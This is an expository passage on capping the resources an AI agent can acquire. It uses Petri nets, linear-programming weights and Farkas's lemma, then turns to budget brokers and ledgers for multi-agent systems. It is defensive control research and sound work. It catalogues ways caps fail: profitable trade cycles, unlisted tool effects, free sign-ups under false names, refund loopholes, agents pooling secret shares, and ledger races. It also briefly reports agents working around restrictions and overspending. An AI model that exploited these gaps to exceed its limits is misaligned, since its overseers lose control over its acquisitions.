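Fees can also prevent an agent from profiting by trading between two banks. Suppose the first bank buys pounds at 1.15 euros and sells them at 1.25, while the second buys at 1.20 and sells at 1.30. An agent that buys pounds from the first bank and sells them to the second loses five cents per pound. If each pound is given a weight between 1.20 and 1.25 euros, no trade at either bank can raise the total value of the agent's holdings. With many resources and many places to trade, checking whether such weights exist is a linear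 programming problem.

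## Calculating a weighted cap from a list of conversions

Looking for a weighted total that no trade can raise also works for goods other than currencies, as long as they come in countable units and the operator can list everything the agent can do with them. A standard computer program will then either find weights that cap a chosen good or show how the agent could make that good without limit.

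### Petri nets

A Petri net is a list of this kind in a standard form. It has a place for each type of good and a transition for each conversion, with finitely many of both. A marking gives the number of units in each place. Each transition removes fixed numbers of units from some places and adds fixed numbers to others, and it can happen only if all its inputs are present. If the agent holds q and carries out transition t, it ends up with

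q − Pre(t) + Post(t),

where Pre(t) lists the inputs and Post(t) the outputs. At the fruit stall, for example, one transition removes an apple and adds two bananas, and eating an apple is a transition with no output.

Computer scientists mostly use Petri nets, often in an equivalent form called vector addition systems, to study programs that run in parallel. *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019) recommends these systems for modelling any discrete resource, such as molecules in a reaction or organisms in a biological process.

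Every Petri net is a resource theory. *Category Theoretic Framework for Chemistry I* (2026) credits Meseguer and Montanari with showing that a net generates a symmetric monoidal category, the structure that Coecke and colleagues require. The objects are bundles of goods, and *Network Models from Petri Nets with Catalysts* (2019) explains that the arrows are whatever one can build by carrying out transitions in sequence and side by side. Few resource theories are simpler, since a bundle is a list of whole numbers and a finite list of transitions generates all the free operations. A transition also has the same effect whatever else the agent holds, so it can't behave like the quantum swap, which looked harmless until it acted on part of a larger system.

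### Turning conversions into inequalities

In a Petri net, an additive monotone must be a weighted total w·q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …, with one weight for each good. It is a monotone exactly when, for every transition t on the list,

w·Post(t) ≤ w·Pre(t).

No conversion may have outputs worth more than its inputs. Checking each conversion once is enough, because anything else the agent holds adds the same amount to both sides.

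Memmi (2025), in *Home Spaces and Semiflows for the Analysis of Parameterized Petri Nets*, states the cap that follows. If the weights are non-negative and satisfy these inequalities, an agent that starts with q₀ can never have more than

(w·q₀)/w_p

units of any good p whose weight w_p is above zero. The units of p alone are worth no more than the whole bundle, which is worth no more than the starting bundle.

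A pair of imaginary reactions from Müller, Flamm and Stadler (2022), in *What makes a reaction network "chemical"?*, shows why the weights must not be negative:

A + B → C + X and C → A + B.

Let A and B have an energy of −5 each, C an energy of −10 and X an energy of −2. Neither reaction raises the total energy, so energy is an additive monotone. But carrying out both reactions turns A + B into A + B + X, and repeating them makes any amount of X. Energy doesn't limit X because each new X lowers the total. Similarly, limiting net worth doesn't limit cash, because a loan adds equally to cash and to debt.

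The operator can find the weights by solving a linear program. To limit a good p, the operator sets its weight to 1, requires the other weights to be non-negative, and minimizes the total value of the starting bundle subject to every inequality. That minimum is the best limit on p that any weighted total can provide. By linear programming duality, it is also the most p the agent could obtain if it could carry out fractions of a conversion and owe goods until a later step supplied them. The true maximum, which is the yield of p, never exceeds this limit and may be lower. *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (2023) points out that the agent reaches the limit only if it can turn everything it has into p.

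Each conversion added to the list adds an inequality, which can rule out some weights but cannot make new ones valid. An operator who is unsure whether a conversion is possible should therefore include it, although the cap may then be looser or may not exist.

### An invented example

Suppose an agent can hold money, GPU-hours (hours of use of a chip of the type that trains AI models) and datasets. It can buy 40 GPU-hours for $100, use 40 GPU-hours to make a dataset, and sell a dataset for $80. These figures are invented. Let m, g and d be the weights of a dollar, a GPU-hour and a dataset.

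| Conversion | Inequality | With weights 1, 2.5 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 → 40 GPU-hours | 40g ≤ 100m | 100 ≤ 100 |
| 40 GPU-hours → 1 dataset | d ≤ 40g | 100 ≤ 100 |
| 1 dataset → $80 | 80m ≤ d | 80 ≤ 100 |

The weights 1, 2.5 and 100 satisfy all three inequalities. An agent that starts with $1,000 has a weighted total of 1,000, so no sequence of trades can leave it with more than $1,000, 400 GPU-hours or 10 datasets. It can reach each of these limits, but only one at a time.

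Other weights also work. If a dollar has weight 1, a dataset can have any weight from 80 to 100. Weights of 1 for a dollar, 2 for a GPU-hour and 80 for a dataset would give an agent with $1,000 a looser limit of 500 GPU-hours. But they would give an agent that starts with 10 datasets a tighter limit of $800, compared with $1,000 under the original weights. The best weights therefore depend on what the agent starts with as well as on the good to be limited.

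As with pounds and euros, an operator can enforce a separate limit on each good by capping the weighted total at the lowest of the limits' weighted values. Under the original weights, limits of $2,000, 200 GPU-hours and 10 datasets are worth 2,000, 500 and 1,000, so a cap of 500 keeps the agent within all three limits.

### When no weights exist

Now raise the price of a dataset to $120. The inequalities become

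120m ≤ d ≤ 40g ≤ 100m,

which is possible only if m is zero, and then g and d must be zero too. The reason is a profitable cycle. The agent spends $100 on 40 GPU-hours, makes a dataset and sells it for $120, which leaves it $20 richer. If an agent with $1,000 buys as much as it can each time, it has $1,200 after one round, $1,440 after two, $1,720 after three and $2,060 after four.

Failure to find weights always has a cause of this sort. Farkas's lemma, a basic theorem about linear inequalities, implies that exactly one of the following is true for any good p and any finite list of conversions:

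- some non-negative weights satisfy all the inequalities and give p a weight above zero;
- some combination of conversions produces a net gain of p and no net loss of anything else.

The two can't both be true, because with such weights no combination of conversions raises the total, but gaining p and losing nothing would raise it. It is harder to show that one of them must be true. If no combination gains p without a loss, a separating surface gives the weights, as in the proof of the rate formula.

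The combination creates p from nothing only on net, because the agent needs working capital to begin. An agent can always run such a cycle if it starts with a stock of every good equal to the number of steps times the largest change in any step (Zuleger 2017, *Ranking Functions for Vector Addition Systems*). For the dataset cycle this is 360 of each good, although $100 alone is enough and an agent with $99 cannot start.

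The same alternative applies to the list as a whole. A net is structurally bounded if no good can grow without limit, whatever the starting bundle. Memmi notes that this is true exactly when positive weights exist for every good. *On the Petri Nets with a Single Shared Place and Beyond* (2020) states that otherwise some combination of transitions adds something and removes nothing overall. Müller and colleagues call this a cornucopia. They prove that a network of reversible reactions has no cornucopia exactly when it has a conservation law with a positive weight for every substance, such as conservation of mass in real chemistry.

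Economists use the alternative to study arbitrage, a combination of trades certain to make a profit. In *Arbitrage and Geometry*, Naiman and Scheinerman (2017) consider a set of investments and a finite number of ways the market could turn out. Either some combination of investments gains in every scenario, or one can assign probabilities to the scenarios so that every investment has an expected gain of zero. The probabilities act as weights, with a dollar in each scenario counted as a separate good. If a share will either rise by 20% or fall by 10%, and there is no interest, the probabilities are ⅓ for the rise and ⅔ for the fall. They prove this theorem from Farkas's lemma, and then the lemma from the theorem.

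Their weights have to balance every trade exactly because they assume that investors can reverse any purchase by selling a borrowed share. Most conversions on an agent's list go only one way. The market in *Multistage Portfolio Optimization* (Bassett and Lê, 2016), where buying and selling prices differ, is a closer match. A consistent price system gives each asset a non-negative price such that no available exchange increases total value. The weights 1, 2.5 and 100 are a consistent price system for the invented example. Bassett and Lê cite a theorem by Kabanov and Stricker that, with finitely many dates and scenarios, such prices exist exactly when there is no arbitrage.

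Naiman and Scheinerman note that real arbitrage opportunities vanish almost as soon as investors discover them, because the investors' trades move prices. Selling thousands of datasets would probably also push their price below $120, which would eventually stop the cycle, but the operator would have no limit on what the agent made before then.

### Income from nothing

If a dataset costs $80 again, and the agent can also earn $5 without using up anything on the list, for example by answering a paid survey, this new action adds the inequality 5m ≤ 0, so a dollar must have zero weight. GPU-hours and datasets must then have zero weight too, because dollars buy them, and the weighted total no longer caps any of the three goods.

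Müller and colleagues call a reaction with outputs and no inputs an import, and observe that every import breaks at least one conservation law of the closed system. The repair is to find something that the import does use up and add it to the list. A survey takes time, so suppose that each one takes an hour and the agent has a fixed number of working hours. The action now turns one hour into $5, and an hour needs a weight of at least 5. An agent with $1,000 and 100 hours has a total of

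1,000 + 5 × 100 = 1,500,

so it can never have more than $1,500, 600 GPU-hours or 15 datasets.

The repair fails if the agent can create more working hours. Suppose it can start a copy of itself that works one hour per GPU-hour. Then $100 buys 40 GPU-hours, which provide 40 working hours and earn $200. At these prices, positive weights exist only if a copy needs at least two GPU-hours for each hour of work. An efficiency improvement that lowered this figure below two would remove the cap, even if prices stayed the same.

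Information causes a similar problem because a seller can keep a copy. If selling a dataset does not use it up, the conversion is

1 dataset → 1 dataset + $80.

The dataset has the same weight on both sides, so 80m ≤ 0 and there is again no cap. This time the operator could restore one by counting buyers. If only ten customers want the dataset and each will pay once, each customer needs a weight of 80, and an agent with $1,000 can never have more than $1,800. The true maximum is $1,700, because the agent has to spend $100 to make the dataset. The weighted cap doesn't include this cost because it depends only on net effects, and the dataset is a catalyst, so its weight cancels out.

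### Prices that change

The weights are valid only for the rates on the list. If GPU-hours become cheaper and $100 buys 50 of them, the weights 1, 2.5 and 100 no longer work, but 1, 2 and 80 do. If $100 buys 51, then 40 GPU-hours cost about $78.43 but a dataset sells for $80, so no positive weights work. An operator who expects prices to vary can list the conversion at each price that might occur and look for weights that work for all of them.

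This can raise false alarms. Suppose that on Monday the agent can buy GPU-hours at $2.50 each and sell them back at $2.40, and on Tuesday it can buy at $3.00 and sell at $2.80. If a dollar has a weight of 1, Monday's prices require a GPU-hour to have a weight between 2.40 and 2.50, and Tuesday's require one between 2.80 and 3.00. No single weight satisfies both, because the agent can buy on Monday and sell on Tuesday, even though it can do so only once.

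The solution is to give each day its own weights and require that no weight rises overnight. On Monday a dollar can have a weight of 1.12 and a GPU-hour 2.80. On Tuesday the dollar's weight drops to 1 and the GPU-hour's stays at 2.80. An agent that starts Monday with $1,000 has a weighted total of 1,120. No trade on either day raises that total, so the agent can have at most $1,120 on Tuesday. It reaches this cap by buying 400 GPU-hours on Monday and selling them on Tuesday. If the same prices came back every week, its money could grow by 12% a week without limit.

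When prices move at random, the absence of arbitrage is not enough to guarantee a cap. Suppose the agent will be able to sell GPU-hours on Tuesday at either $2.80 or $2.00, but nobody knows which. Buying on Monday is then a gamble, so there is no arbitrage, and Kabanov and Stricker's theorem provides consistent prices. These may change from day to day, provided that today's price is the average of tomorrow's possible prices under suitable probabilities. But if Tuesday's price is $2.80, the agent still ends with $1,120. For a cap to hold in every outcome, the list of conversions has to include each possible outcome as if the agent could choose it. A $10 lottery ticket then becomes a conversion of $10 into the jackpot, and the operator has to count tickets or forbid them.

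### Bulk discounts and indivisible goods

Discounts for large orders can be listed as extra conversions. If the supplier also sells 400 GPU-hours for $900, the highest possible weight for a GPU-hour falls from 2.5 to 2.25. The limit for an agent with $1,000 is then 444 GPU-hours, close to the 440 it can buy. For an agent with $100 the limit is 44, although it can buy only 40, because the weights apply the bulk price to every purchase.

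If a bigger discount brought the cost of the large lot below $800, anyone who could afford it would make a profit on datasets, and no positive weights would exist. An agent with $500 could not afford the lot and would be no more dangerous than before, but a weighted total could not be used to show this. An additive monotone must give $5,000 exactly ten times the value of $500, so it cannot limit the smaller sum while leaving the larger one unlimited.

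*On the Nonemptiness of the Core* (2026) includes a theorem that, even when prices are not proportional to quantity, there is no arbitrage exactly when some linear valuation never exceeds the market cost. If the price per GPU-hour kept falling towards zero as orders grew, no such valuation could give GPU-hours a positive value. The yield would still limit what a given budget could buy, but the operator would have to calculate it separately for each budget.

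Conversions that happen only in whole units cause a smaller error. An agent with $99 can't buy anything, but its cap calculated from the weights is 39.6 GPU-hours. That figure is exact for a hundred such agents who pool their money, since $9,900 buys 3,960 GPU-hours, or 39.6 each. *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids* shows that additive monotones describe conversion in bulk, so they can't reflect obstacles that disappear at a larger scale.

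Requiring whole-number conversions cannot produce a cap that holds for every starting bundle if none exists when fractions are allowed. If a fractional combination of conversions creates something from nothing, multiplying it by a common denominator gives a whole-number combination that does the same, though the agent may need a larger starting bundle to carry it out.

### What an exact answer costs

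An operator who finds the linear limit too loose might want the true maximum. Computer scientists study two exact questions about Petri nets: whether an agent can end up with exactly a given bundle (reachability), and whether it can get at least that much of every good (coverability). A cap of 400 GPU-hours holds if the agent can't get 401 or more, so checking a cap is usually a coverability question. Künnemann, Mazowiecki and colleagues (2023) write in *Coverability in VASS Revisited* that checking safety conditions for software is usually one too.

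Coverability is decidable but can be extremely expensive. Lipton showed in 1976 that on some lists even the shortest way to reach the target takes a doubly exponential number of steps, and Rackoff showed in 1978 that an exponential amount of memory is always enough to settle the question. Künnemann and colleagues closed the remaining gap between these results. With d goods and a problem of size n, where a price of $100 adds 100 to n, any target that the agent can cover is within

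n^(2^O(d))

steps, where O(d) means at most a constant times d. If the constant were 1, ten goods and a size of 1,000 would give a number of steps with more than 3,000 digits. *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems* (2025) describes this limit as optimal. Künnemann and colleagues also show that no algorithm can be fundamentally faster than a search of this length, if a widely believed conjecture called the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

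These are worst cases, and Künnemann and colleagues report that many programs for coverability work well in practice. A common method starts from the forbidden bundle and works backwards to the smallest bundles from which the agent could reach it. In the example with datasets at $120, the agent can reach $10,000 if it starts with at least $100, 40 GPU-hours or one dataset. An agent with only $99 and 39 GPU-hours cannot. The operator could not have learned this from the weights, because the only weights in that example are zero.

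Reachability is much harder. Mayr proved in 1981 that an algorithm exists, but its complexity remained unknown for decades. In 2019, Leroux and Schmitz proved an upper bound given by the Ackermann function. Czerwiński and Orlikowski (2021), in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete*, proved a matching lower bound, as Leroux did independently. Czerwiński and Orlikowski define the Ackermann function using a sequence of functions. The first doubles a number, and each later one applies the previous function n times, starting from 1. The second is therefore 2ⁿ, and the third is a tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one below. The Ackermann function applies the nth function to n. Its first three values are 2, 4 and 16, and the fourth is a tower of 65,536 twos.

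The difference arises because an exact target can require that a stock be empty at the end. Künnemann and colleagues describe this as allowing one test for zero on each good. If the agent's conversions could include such tests at any time, both questions would be undecidable, like the corresponding questions about some lists of quantum operations. For example, a free trial open only to customers with no balance includes a test for zero. The operator can ignore that condition and list the trial as always available. Weights calculated from that list are still valid, because the change only gives the agent more options, but there may be no positive weights.

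Linear programs, by contrast, take polynomial time, and solvers routinely handle thousands of goods and conversions. Zuleger points out that deciding whether a system must eventually run out of moves similarly takes polynomial time for all starting bundles at once, but can take exponential space for one particular bundle. *Efficient Algorithms for Asymptotic Bounds on Termination Time in VASS* (2018) adds that common solvers look for the weights and for the cycle that rules them out simultaneously, so a single run can produce either one. Either answer is easy to check by hand, weights by comparing the two sides of each conversion and a cycle by adding up its steps.

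Weights can also make the exact question manageable. If every good has a positive weight, the agent can reach only finitely many bundles. With datasets at $80 and a starting balance of $1,000, there are at most 1,166 bundles, which a computer can search almost instantly. But the number of bundles grows quickly with the number of goods. Twenty goods with up to 100 units of each allow about 10⁴⁰ bundles, and Künnemann and colleagues give evidence that no general method does much better than searching through them.

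## Applying a monotone cap to an AI agent and checking it

In the model, weights such as 1, 2.5 and 100 cap what an agent can acquire. Whether they cap a real agent depends on how accurate the list of conversions and the record of the agent's holdings are. The guarantee takes only a few lines to prove, so most of the work is checking its premises.

### The guarantee

Let x₀ be everything the agent holds at the start and xₜ everything it holds after t actions. Suppose that every action available to it is a free operation of some resource theory, that M is a monotone of that theory with M(x₀) ≤ c, and that the agent gets nothing except through those actions. Then M(xₜ) ≤ c for every t.

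The proof is by induction. The claim holds at the start by assumption. If it holds after t actions, the next action is a free operation, so xₜ ⪰ xₜ₊₁ and therefore

M(xₜ₊₁) ≤ M(xₜ) ≤ c.

The argument does not depend on the agent's goals, intelligence or honesty. An agent that spends a year looking for a way around the cap is still carrying out a sequence of free operations, and the induction covers sequences of any length.

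Gifts and income fit in if M is additive. When the agent receives r₁, r₂, … from outside, its total is never more than

M(x₀) + M(r₁) + M(r₂) + …,

because the conversions in between cannot raise it. An agent that starts at 700 under a cap of 1,000 can therefore safely receive things worth 300. It can receive more only if the operator measures its holdings again and finds that they have fallen.

A cap is harder to set when actions have random outcomes, because some quantities, such as the entropy of entanglement, can rise in a lucky outcome. If M is never negative and its expected value after the next action, given everything so far, never exceeds its current value, then Ville's inequality limits the chance that M ever reaches c to M(x₀)/c. An agent that starts at 100 therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 1,000, whatever strategy it uses. But an operator running a hundred such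 agents could see ten of them reach 1,000.

### Listing the actions and counting what comes in

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that agents may combine their tools in ways that nobody foresaw. The guarantee still holds for new combinations if every effect of each tool is on the list, but the induction can fail at the first unlisted effect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models working around restrictions, among other unintended actions, which suggests that operators' lists of what their agents can do are incomplete.

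A general tool such as a web browser makes the list very long because it adds every action that any website offers. Engineers can shorten the list by sending all the agent's traffic through a gateway that blocks unrecognized traffic. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies this idea to what an agent acquires. A program called a broker sits between the agent and the outside world and quarantines each new account, credential or rented computer. The broker determines what the item actually allows, then releases it only if the agent's holdings as a whole would still satisfy a set of rules. If the broker cannot determine what an item allows, it must use the worst case or refuse the item.

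Checking only the purchase would not be enough. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has permission to spend $20 renting a computer that can only read data. The price, seller and order are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credentials. A spending limit would not detect this, because the agent spends $20 with or without the credentials.

Some acquisitions cost nothing. In another example, an agent that is allowed only one helper signs up for four free ones under four names. In a third, an agent buys a credential and gets a refund, but the credential still works. The purchase and refund together produce a credential from nothing, so any monotone that is a weighted total must give the credential zero weight and cannot cap it. Such a total can cap the credential only if the refund uses up the credential or something else in limited supply.

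Zhu and Wang tested their rules on 60 scripted sequences of events covering five kinds of resource. The rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, which is good evidence that they stop attacks somebody has already thought of. The proofs cover only registered types of acquisition and assume that every acquisition and every protected use goes through the broker. Without restrictions of this kind, it is undecidable whether a system can acquire a given right.

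### Agents that pool their holdings

Checking each agent separately can miss what several agents hold together. Suppose a password k is 128 random bits. One agent holds another random string r, and a second agent holds k ⊕ r, which is k with a bit flipped wherever r has a 1. Either string alone is equally likely to be any of the 2¹²⁸ possibilities, whatever the password is, so it reveals nothing about the password. Together, the two agents can work out the password.

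Let M be 1 for a holding that gives access to the locked account and 0 for any other. M is 0 for each agent's holding and 1 for their combined holdings, so each agent stays within a cap of zero separately, but they exceed it when they cooperate.

An additive monotone could handle two physical tokens that open a safe only when used together. If the open safe has a weight of 1, the tokens' weights must add up to at least 1. Weights of 1 and 0 are enough, so the operator only has to guard one token. But agents can copy strings, and an operation that turns one string into two copies requires 2w ≤ w. The string's weight w must therefore be zero, and so must the password's. M still works as a monotone, but the operator has to evaluate it on everyone's combined holdings.

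Zhu and Wang give an example with the same structure, in which an agent may have permission to read sensitive data or to publish on the internet, but not both. Their broker pools all current permissions from the same issuer to the same controller, so opening a new account does not reset a limit. Agents under different controllers remain separate. An operator that cannot tell which of its own agents are cooperating can assume they all are. The operator can treat other people's agents as part of the outside world and count anything they hand over as an arrival.

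With an additive monotone, the operator needs only the sum of the agents' values, but a system can still get that sum wrong. Microsoft describes a bug in TokenOps, its system for controlling what agents spend. Two agents shared a $2 limit, but each kept its own count from zero, so together they could spend $4 while passing every check. The engineers fixed this with a single shared ledger. In 27 trials, TokenOps cut the average cost of a run from 6.8 cents to 1.4 and raised the number of runs that finished within their limit from 18 to 26. Part of the saving came from switching agents to cheaper models and interrupting loops before they reached the limit.

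Agents that share a ledger can still exceed the cap if several read the balance before any of them has recorded its spending. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 incidents of agents overspending in 21 software projects and reproduced this kind of failure. An unprotected shared counter let the agents overspend in all 30 trials, while three properly designed alternatives never did. Khan's own alternative, written in the programming language Rust, makes the compiler reject any program that copies a budget or spends it after handing it to a sub-agent. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked just as well.

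### Measuring before the agent acts

An operator can enforce a cap only on a quantity it can measure or bound from above. Even figures for the cost of running an agent often arrive late. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two agents in a research system that spent eleven days asking each other for clarification. The team found out when it received a $47,000 bill.

Ye and Tan's system gives each agent a contract with separate limits on tokens, calls, time and money. An agent that delegates work must divide its budget into parts that total no more than the whole. In 50 trials with a researcher, an analyst and a report writer, no allocation broke this rule. One agent nevertheless used 56,000 tokens of a 40,000-token budget before the monitor halted it. The rule covers only how agents divide their budgets, and a call's token count is known only after the call ends. Checking between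 calls therefore limits an agent's token use to its budget plus the largest call it could make.

A stricter method sets aside the most a call could cost before the agent makes it, then returns whatever the call did not use. This can be wasteful. With Khan's default estimate, the method reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. If a $1 call needs a $5 reservation, an agent with $4 left has to stop, although it could pay for four more calls.

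Overestimates like these keep a cap safe, but underestimates can let spending exceed it. Some models generate hidden reasoning tokens, which the provider charges for but the output limit does not restrict. For these models, Khan recommends relying mainly on the provider's own controls. The method also depends on providers reporting their charges truthfully.

### Whether the dangerous outcomes are above the cap

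An agent can stay within a cap and still cause harm if the cap is too high. To exclude a set of outcomes D, the operator has to set the cap c below M(d) for every d in D. In the invented example with datasets at $80, suppose an agent with 300 GPU-hours or more could train a model the operator wants to rule out. With a weight of 2.5 per GPU-hour, 300 GPU-hours are worth 750, so the cap has to be below 750.

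If the agent's legitimate work requires $900, the operator cannot use a monotone cap to allow that money while excluding 300 GPU-hours. The agent can convert $900 into 360 GPU-hours, so every monotone is at least as high for $900 as for 360 GPU-hours, and any cap that allows the money also allows the GPU-hours.

In general, some monotone can separate what the agent needs from the dangerous outcomes exactly when no sequence of conversions turns what it needs into a dangerous outcome. In that case, let f be 1 for every resource from which the agent could reach a dangerous outcome and 0 for the rest. The function f is a yield and therefore a monotone, and capping it at zero excludes every dangerous outcome. If such a sequence exists, the operator has to remove one of the conversions, for example by not letting the agent buy GPU-hours.

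Many harms take little money or computing power, which is a serious objection to capping either. The Bottleneck Labs agent that billed strangers more than $12,000 needed very few resources to send its invoices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that people can misuse AI systems to cause severe harm even when those systems have little autonomy. A cap on money that allows an agent's ordinary work cannot rule out an outcome that costs less than that work.

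The operator can instead count the harmful act itself as a resource, for example by giving the agent ten permissions to send an invoice and no way to get more. The agent can then send at most ten invoices, but any of them could be fraudulent. Caps are better suited to harms that require a large amount of a resource, such as training a powerful model.

### Budgets for agents that delegate

Several systems from 2026 come with proofs that agents cannot enlarge a budget by passing parts of it to one another. The method in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (Talluri, Anne and colleagues, 2026) checks this before any model runs. For each of six quantities, what an agent uses plus what it allots to its sub-agents must stay within that agent's limit.

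| | Iterations | Tool calls | Tokens | Seconds | Retries | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's budget | 30 | 100 | 500,000 | 300 | 5 | 3 |
| Sub-agents' budgets combined | 30 | 100 | 160,000 | 210 | 5 | 2 |

The budgets fit, although the orchestrator has no iterations, tool calls or retries left for itself.

The theorem is that the whole group never uses more than the first agent's budget. The proof is another induction, this time upwards from the agents that do not delegate. Those agents stay within their own budgets, and if every sub-agent's branch stays within its budget, the parent's branch does too. The theorem assumes each tool call uses a fixed amount of the budget. If the amount varies at random, the proof limits only the expected use. Talluri and colleagues compare their result to conservation laws in Petri nets, but in their system none of the six quantities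 converts into another.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, limits the number of steps instead. If each action uses at least some minimum amount of a budget, and nothing replenishes the budget, the agent can take at most

budget ÷ minimum cost

actions. With $10 and a minimum of 2 cents, that is 500 actions. The limit no longer applies if some actions are free or if the agent can earn money. An agent that spends 2 cents to make 3 can go on indefinitely.

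Lost messages cause a different problem. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) illustrates it with two workers who may make one payment each. Worker B makes its payment. Worker A requests a payment but gets no reply, so its controller assumes the request failed and returns A's permission to the common pool. B uses that permission for a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, so the workers have made three payments with permission for two.

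Zhu and Wang's protocol withholds A's permission until there is proof that the payment went through or that it never can. If no proof ever arrives, nobody can use that permission again. The protocol keeps separate accounts for money, paid calls, disclosures to particular recipients and other quantities. It forbids exchange between them unless someone authorizes a conversion contract, so in effect there is no bank and the caps remain separate. The proofs assume that the agent can carry out protected actions only through the system's gateway.

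### Permission to spend and what it buys

These budget systems conserve only permissions to spend, not everything an agent can obtain. A ledger with $1,000 left shows the same balance whether $100 buys 40 GPU-hours or 80, and the balance doesn't change if a stranger gives the agent a free account. The remaining permission is a monotone only in a theory where permissions are the only resources. To limit GPU-hours as well, the operator must know how permissions convert into goods and then calculate weights.

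No published work appears to apply resource theories to caps on AI agents. Banu describes budgets as an ordered commutative monoid, the same structure that remains of a resource theory when only convertibility matters, but the order in Banu only compares amounts of a budget and does not describe exchanges between different resources. The broker in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* is the closest practical system, since it checks what the agent actually gets. But it works by refusing individual acquisitions and does not look for a quantity that acquisitions cannot raise. Nobody seems to have published a list of a real agent's conversions with their rates, let alone calculated weights from it.

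### What a monotone adds to a gateway

A gateway that checks every action can enforce a limit on any quantity, whether or not it is a monotone, by blocking any action that would exceed the limit. Monotones become useful when the agent can act without going through the gateway, for example by renting a computer and trading from there. To enforce a cap on an additive monotone, the operator only has to check what the agent started with and what comes in from outside. Nothing the agent does on the rented computer can raise the total above the sum of those two, provided that everything it can do there is on the list of free operations.

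The operator does not have to predict the agent's behaviour. Sienicki and Sienicki note that additional resources could help a system pursue its objective even when acquiring them is not a goal in itself, depending on the system and its constraints. A monotone cap holds whether or not they help. It also holds if the agent gets better at planning, because a better planner only finds better sequences of the listed conversions, and the cap already covers the best one.

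Foster argues that limits which take effect only after an agent has overspent come too late, since the agent may already have done something irreversible. A monotone cap rules out the excess before the agent takes its first action. It also helps the operator find mistakes, because M can exceed c only if the list is missing an action, something has come in uncounted, or a measurement is wrong.

### Markets, inventions and trust

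An agent with internet access can trade with millions of people, and a single profitable cycle of trades can leave no positive weights for the monotone. One remedy is to put the agent in a smaller economy, with prepaid balances at a few named suppliers and no account that strangers can pay into. This would suit an agent that writes software but not one that runs a shop. For a shop, customers could pay into an account that only the operator controls, and the operator could give the agent an allowance. An allowance of $100 a week adds $5,200 over a year, which the cap has to cover unless the operator regularly checks what the agent has left. The operator also has to resist if the agent argues for a larger allowance.

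New inventions are harder to deal with, because an agent that does research may create conversions that did not exist when the operator wrote the list. Physical limits are the least affected. Eight GPUs running for a day supply 192 GPU-hours whatever anyone invents, so a cap of 192 still holds. But a dangerous action may now require less than the cap allows. If training the forbidden model used to take 300 GPU-hours and a new method cuts that to 150, the agent can train it without exceeding the cap.

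An operator can prepare for new or more efficient conversions by leaving a margin, listing conversions that look possible but do not exist yet, and giving the cap an expiry date. If the computing power needed for a given result halved every year, a fourfold margin would last two years. The margin also limits what the agent can do in the meantime, especially if its useful work needs a lot of computing power.

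Trust and knowledge are hard to measure, because a customer's trust has no unit and an agent that sells what it knows still knows it. One option is to measure trust when it turns into something else. When a customer lends the agent money or gives it access to an account, the operator can count the loan or the access as an arrival.

The operator can also treat trust and knowledge as free states. The operator assumes that the agent knows everything and that everybody trusts it, then looks for quantities the agent still cannot raise. Money fails this test, because a trusted agent could borrow it and a knowledgeable one could earn it by selling advice. The number of GPU-hours available in a locked machine room passes, as long as the people with keys refuse to add more machines. This approach leaves fewer quantities to cap, but the caps do not depend on estimating what the agent knows.

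### Recognizing a resource

Applying a monotone cap to an agent requires knowing which parts of the world to track. Money is easy to recognize as a resource because more of it is usually better and amounts add up. Other things that help an agent may be less obvious. For example, an entrepreneur with no money or contacts might understand an industry so well that investors are almost certain to back the project. If the accounts leave out this understanding, the entrepreneur will seem to have gotten money from nothing, but including it means deciding how much of it the entrepreneur has and whether raising money uses it up.

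Ideally, a procedure could take a complete description of an unfamiliar world, such as a simulation with its own laws of physics, and identify the resources in it without first being told what the agents are or what they find useful. No general procedure of this kind is known.

If the operator already has a list of operations, it can run the backward search for Petri nets from a dangerous outcome. Anything in the bundles the search finds counts as a resource for the cap. With datasets at $120, for example, an operator who was tracking only money would learn to track datasets too. But the search needs a description that somebody has already divided into goods and conversions, so it cannot find reputation if the description leaves it out.

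Operators can also give otherwise identical agents different amounts of something and compare what they achieve, as the FrontierML benchmark does with money. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that there is no agreed single measure of AI capability. Each experiment therefore has to use a particular task, and a resource that makes no difference to one task may be decisive for another. Small trials can also miss a resource that matters only in large amounts, like the house in Krämer and del Rio's example, and experimenters can only vary things they have already thought of.
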